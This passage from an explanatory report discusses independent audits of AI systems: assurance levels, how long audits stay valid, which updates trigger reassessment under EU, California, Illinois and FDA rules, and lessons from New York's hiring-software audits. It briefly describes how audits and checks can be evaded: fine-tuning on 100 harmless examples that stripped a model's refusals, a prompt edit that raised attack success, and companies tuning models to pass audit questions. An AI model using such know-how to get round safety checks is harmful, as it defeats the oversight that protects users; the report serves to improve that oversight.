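| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
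| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; some access to internals, training and test logs, past incidents and staff | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; policies that staff do not follow | Faults in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and records, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
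| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Unlike the first level, AAL-2 requires the auditor to confirm that the model she examined is the one customers receive, for instance by comparing statistical signatures of the two models' outputs. Without this check, a company could honestly provide one version for audit while a routing error sends customers to another.

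The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. It estimated that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily.

These levels describe how thoroughly an auditor investigates, but nobody has measured how often an audit at each level reaches the wrong conclusion. A buyer therefore can't translate "moderate assurance" into a probability that a safeguard works. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would benefit from wider auditing. The distinctions are still useful, because a company that advertises a three-week test as "an independent audit" would have to disclose that it reached only the lowest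 level.

### When an audit expires

A yearly audit is easy to plan and enforce, but its findings may be out of date for most of the year. Chauvin and colleagues' hourly tracking of model APIs found about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance that an endpoint changes at least once between two annual audits is:

1 − e^(−0.86) ≈ 58%

With an audit every six months, the chance is still 35 per cent. Many of these changes may have been harmless, but the tracking probably missed others.

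Requiring an audit when a system changes puts the effort where it is more likely to matter. A company that leaves a system alone for a year pays for no extra work, while one that connects a payment tool gets a review at once. However, it is hard to define which changes should require an audit. Companies will either stop fixing small faults or ignore the rule if it covers every edit, but limiting it to "material" changes gives them a financial reason to call each change minor.

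If evaluators work inside a company continuously, no one has to predict which update will matter. An evaluator there can read test results before a release and ask questions while staff can still change their minds. But she may come to depend on the people she is supposed to judge. American bank regulators have faced this criticism over examiners who spent years inside the same large bank. Rotating evaluators reduces the risk, but each new one needs time to learn how the company works.

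Brundage and colleagues would combine all three. An auditor would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in API behaviour and configuration. Each finding would state the conditions it depends on, including the model version and safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the finding would lose its valid status until someone reviewed it. Similarly, a certified aviation organisation that no longer meets the requirements has to seek an amendment to its approval. But AI systems change much more often than airlines do, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a review.

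### Rules on which updates count

The EU's AI Act requires a new *conformity assessment*, a check that a system meets the legal requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification*. This is a change after release that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Providers of most high-risk systems, including recruitment software, can carry out the assessment themselves, so a substantial modification often doesn't require an independent auditor.

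A separate test for general-purpose models determines when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes legally responsible as a provider. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If training the original took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, another company would exceed the threshold by using more than 10²⁵ to modify it.

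Compute is a poor measure of how much an update weakens safety. Guo and colleagues made a Llama model comply with most harmful requests by training it on 100 harmless examples. By a common rule of thumb (six calculations per weight per token), this would take less than a millionth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. A company can therefore make a model dangerous while staying below the threshold. The guidelines are meant to assign legal duties, though, and most small modifiers could not meet all of a developer's obligations.

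The EU's voluntary Code of Practice ties reassessment more closely to whether an update affects safety. Developers of models with systemic risk submit a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They must update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have changed what the model can do. If they make the change deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before release. For their most capable models, they must also update the report every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

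California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define the phrase. Large developers must publish a *frontier AI framework* that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they decide when a modification is large enough to require a new report. This lets the rule adapt to different models, but two companies could treat the same update differently and both comply.

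The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI medical devices seek advance approval for a range of updates. A *predetermined change control plan* describes the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that looks for lung tumours in X-rays and plans to retrain it on images from new scanners. Its plan might require the new version to detect at least 94 per cent of tumours and wrongly flag at most 8 per cent of healthy patients. If the retrained software meets both requirements, the company can release it without another application. The company has to apply again if it wants to use the software on children and the plan doesn't cover them.

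The FDA's approach avoids much of the argument over what counts as a large change, because the company and the regulator agree on that beforehand. It suits X-ray software, which has a narrow task and reliable reference answers. A plan for a general chatbot would have to cover a much wider range of behaviour, and an update could stay within every limit in the plan and still introduce a fault that nobody had thought to measure.

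### Three triggers in place of "material change"

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing phrases such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each with its own consequence:

- A *capability trigger* requires a full re-evaluation. It applies if benchmark scores shift beyond a set threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety questions, or the system gains a dangerous ability it did not have before.
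- A *drift trigger* requires the company to update its documentation. It applies if answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a set threshold, even if nobody has found the change harmful.
- A *component trigger* requires the company to log and disclose the change within a fixed time. It applies to any change in the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens) or compute used per answer.

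Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and choosing real ones would be difficult. Suppose a capability trigger activates when the refusal rate changes by more than two percentage points, and a tester asks each version a separate set of 500 questions. If both versions have a true refusal rate of 90 per cent, chance alone would activate the trigger about 29 per cent of the time.

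Comparing each update with the last fully evaluated version, rather than the version just before it, would catch declines that build up over several updates. Otherwise, a developer could make ten updates that each lower the refusal rate by one point without reaching a two-point threshold, even though the rate would end up ten points lower than at the last audit.

A company may also train its model to do well on the questions used to decide whether an update requires a new audit, while the model's behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the questions or giving qualified outsiders a private set, though they don't expect either measure to eliminate the problem.

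### One sentence in a system prompt

To compare these rules, suppose a large developer adds one sentence to its chatbot's system prompt that tells the chatbot to give users the benefit of the doubt. The weights stay the same, but the attack success rate on a fixed set of dangerous requests rises from 2 to 9 per cent. For the rules on high-risk systems and medical devices, the example in the table is the same sentence added to a product of that kind.

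| Rule | Does the new sentence trigger it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, if the provider had not planned the change and it affects compliance | New conformity assessment, often by the provider itself |
| EU compute threshold | No, because editing a prompt uses no training compute | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, if the developer has measured the increase | New risk assessment and updated report |
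| SB 53 | Only if the developer's own framework counts it as a substantial modification of the model | New transparency report |
| FDA change control plan | No, if the plan covers the change and the tests succeed | Release without a new application; otherwise the manufacturer may have to apply |
| Brundage and colleagues' expiring findings | Yes, if the change to the safety settings is material | The finding loses its valid status until someone reviews it |
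| Component trigger | Yes | Logged disclosure |
| Drift trigger | Yes, if the answers shift beyond the threshold | Updated documentation |
| Capability trigger | Yes, if the change in refusals exceeds the threshold | Full re-evaluation |

Most of these rules depend on a measurement that the developer may never make. If it doesn't rerun its safety tests after the edit, it won't learn that attacks now succeed more often, so it will have no reason to update its report under the Code. The component trigger is harder to miss because it depends only on whether someone changed the prompt. But it would produce many notices, most of them about trivial edits. It may be most useful for telling deployers and auditors when to run their own tests.

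### Audit laws and pledges

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of developers of the most advanced models. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and that the audits start a year later. Only the largest developers must be audited. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those in California and New York.

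The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published in part. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and can restrict the auditor's notes.

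The auditor's report has to describe any material failures to comply, assess the company's internal controls, explain the audit methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

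The law calls for an "audit of compliance" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026), in which the auditor checks whether the developer has published a suitable framework and followed it. The law doesn't expressly require the auditor to attack the model or rerun a safety test. The law also concerns only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

Even so, the audit could discourage companies from quietly weakening safeguards. A company has to explain in its framework when an update counts as a substantial modification, and an auditor could check a year's updates to see whether the company applied its own definition. The check might come 11 months after a bad release, but a company that expects it has a reason to keep records.

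California's SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set rules for approving *independent verification organisations*, auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. In a press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. McNerney's office calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for such assessments. But the law doesn't require any company to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that an audit took place, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

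A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered people may not sell or conduct audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't seek a job with a company while auditing it. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules. Registration may prevent obvious conflicts of interest, but it doesn't prove that an auditor can find a hidden weakness in a model.

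None of these state requirements had produced an audit by the end of 2026. In the meantime, the only commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

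Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could examine updates before release, which the Illinois audits will not necessarily do. The pledges do not show that any evaluator has started work, however. To confirm that, outsiders would need a published report that names the evaluator, the versions examined and the access given.

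### What happened in New York

New York City has required one kind of AI audit since July 2023, when it began to enforce Local Law 144. Employers who rely on software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before they use it. They must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The main measure is the *impact ratio*:

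impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the group selected most often

If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor one and keep using the software.

For their 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law applies only if the software replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether that is the case. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, decided that it didn't apply, or used no such software.

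In another 2024 study, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and concluded that it had failed to create an effective system of audits. Its definitions were unclear, including who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors and companies had to work out what they meant in practice.

The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the responsible city department. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach the right place. Most rejected applicants probably didn't know that software had assessed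 them, so they had no reason to complain.

A yearly audit requirement can leave an updated system unaudited for months. If the vendor retrains the software two months after an audit, the employer can keep using it for another ten months, while the published ratios still describe the old version.

This record is evidence against a badly enforced audit duty, but it is weaker evidence about whether a thorough audit can find faults. Illinois has avoided some of New York's mistakes. Its law covers a few very large developers that the state can identify by revenue and compute, and they must send a redacted audit report to the attorney general. But the law sets no safety threshold that a model must meet, and it also depends on a public office being willing to read the reports and act on them.

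### Objections to auditing

Critics object that an auditor who relies on a company for her income has a reason to please it. Illinois and California prohibit fees that depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues consider this insufficient because an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. They suggest limits on how much of a firm's revenue comes from one client, public registers of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also call for paying auditors in ways that don't involve the company directly.

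An experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat supports that last suggestion. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that auditors whom the factories chose and paid often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Software is harder to measure than smoke, so repeating an AI auditor's work might reveal fewer errors. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much the method of payment contributed.

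Developers worry that an auditor with access to weights or unpublished attacks could leak them, and that a detailed public report could help an attacker. Companies already let financial auditors and prospective buyers read sensitive documents under strict controls, and AI developers could do the same. Some material may also need technical protection. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried hardware that lets two parties run an evaluation without revealing their secrets to each other, but so far only with small systems that were not in public use.

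Secrecy towards the public is the more serious problem. Illinois lets developers redact their published reports to protect trade secrets or security, and readers can't check whether a missing paragraph describes a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. The state can demand a fuller copy, but that copy may also be redacted. Publishing at least the audited version, the audit dates, the auditor's access and the assurance level would let deployers judge whether the audit still applies to the system they use, without revealing how to attack it.

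Audit costs matter least to the largest developers. At the estimated price, an AAL-1 audit would take at most 0.12 per cent of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million a year. A small online shop could not pay $300,000 to have its chatbot examined, and even a large developer would resist paying that for every release, since ten audits a year would cost at least $3 million. An auditor can reduce the cost by re-examining only the parts that changed and their connections to the rest. But she may then miss an unexpected interaction, such as the one at Anthropic, where a workaround had been hiding a second bug.

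An audit can also make people too confident. A customer who sees a certificate may reasonably assume the product is safe, even though the auditor only checked, six months earlier, that the company was following its own policy. Companies might then spend less on their own tests. Brundage and colleagues propose that reports state their scope, level of assurance and conditions, and that findings lapse when those conditions no longer hold. This would help people who read the report, but many will see only the word "audited". A public page showing whether the audit still covers the current version would be harder to misread, provided the company or the auditor changed the status as soon as an update made the findings invalid.
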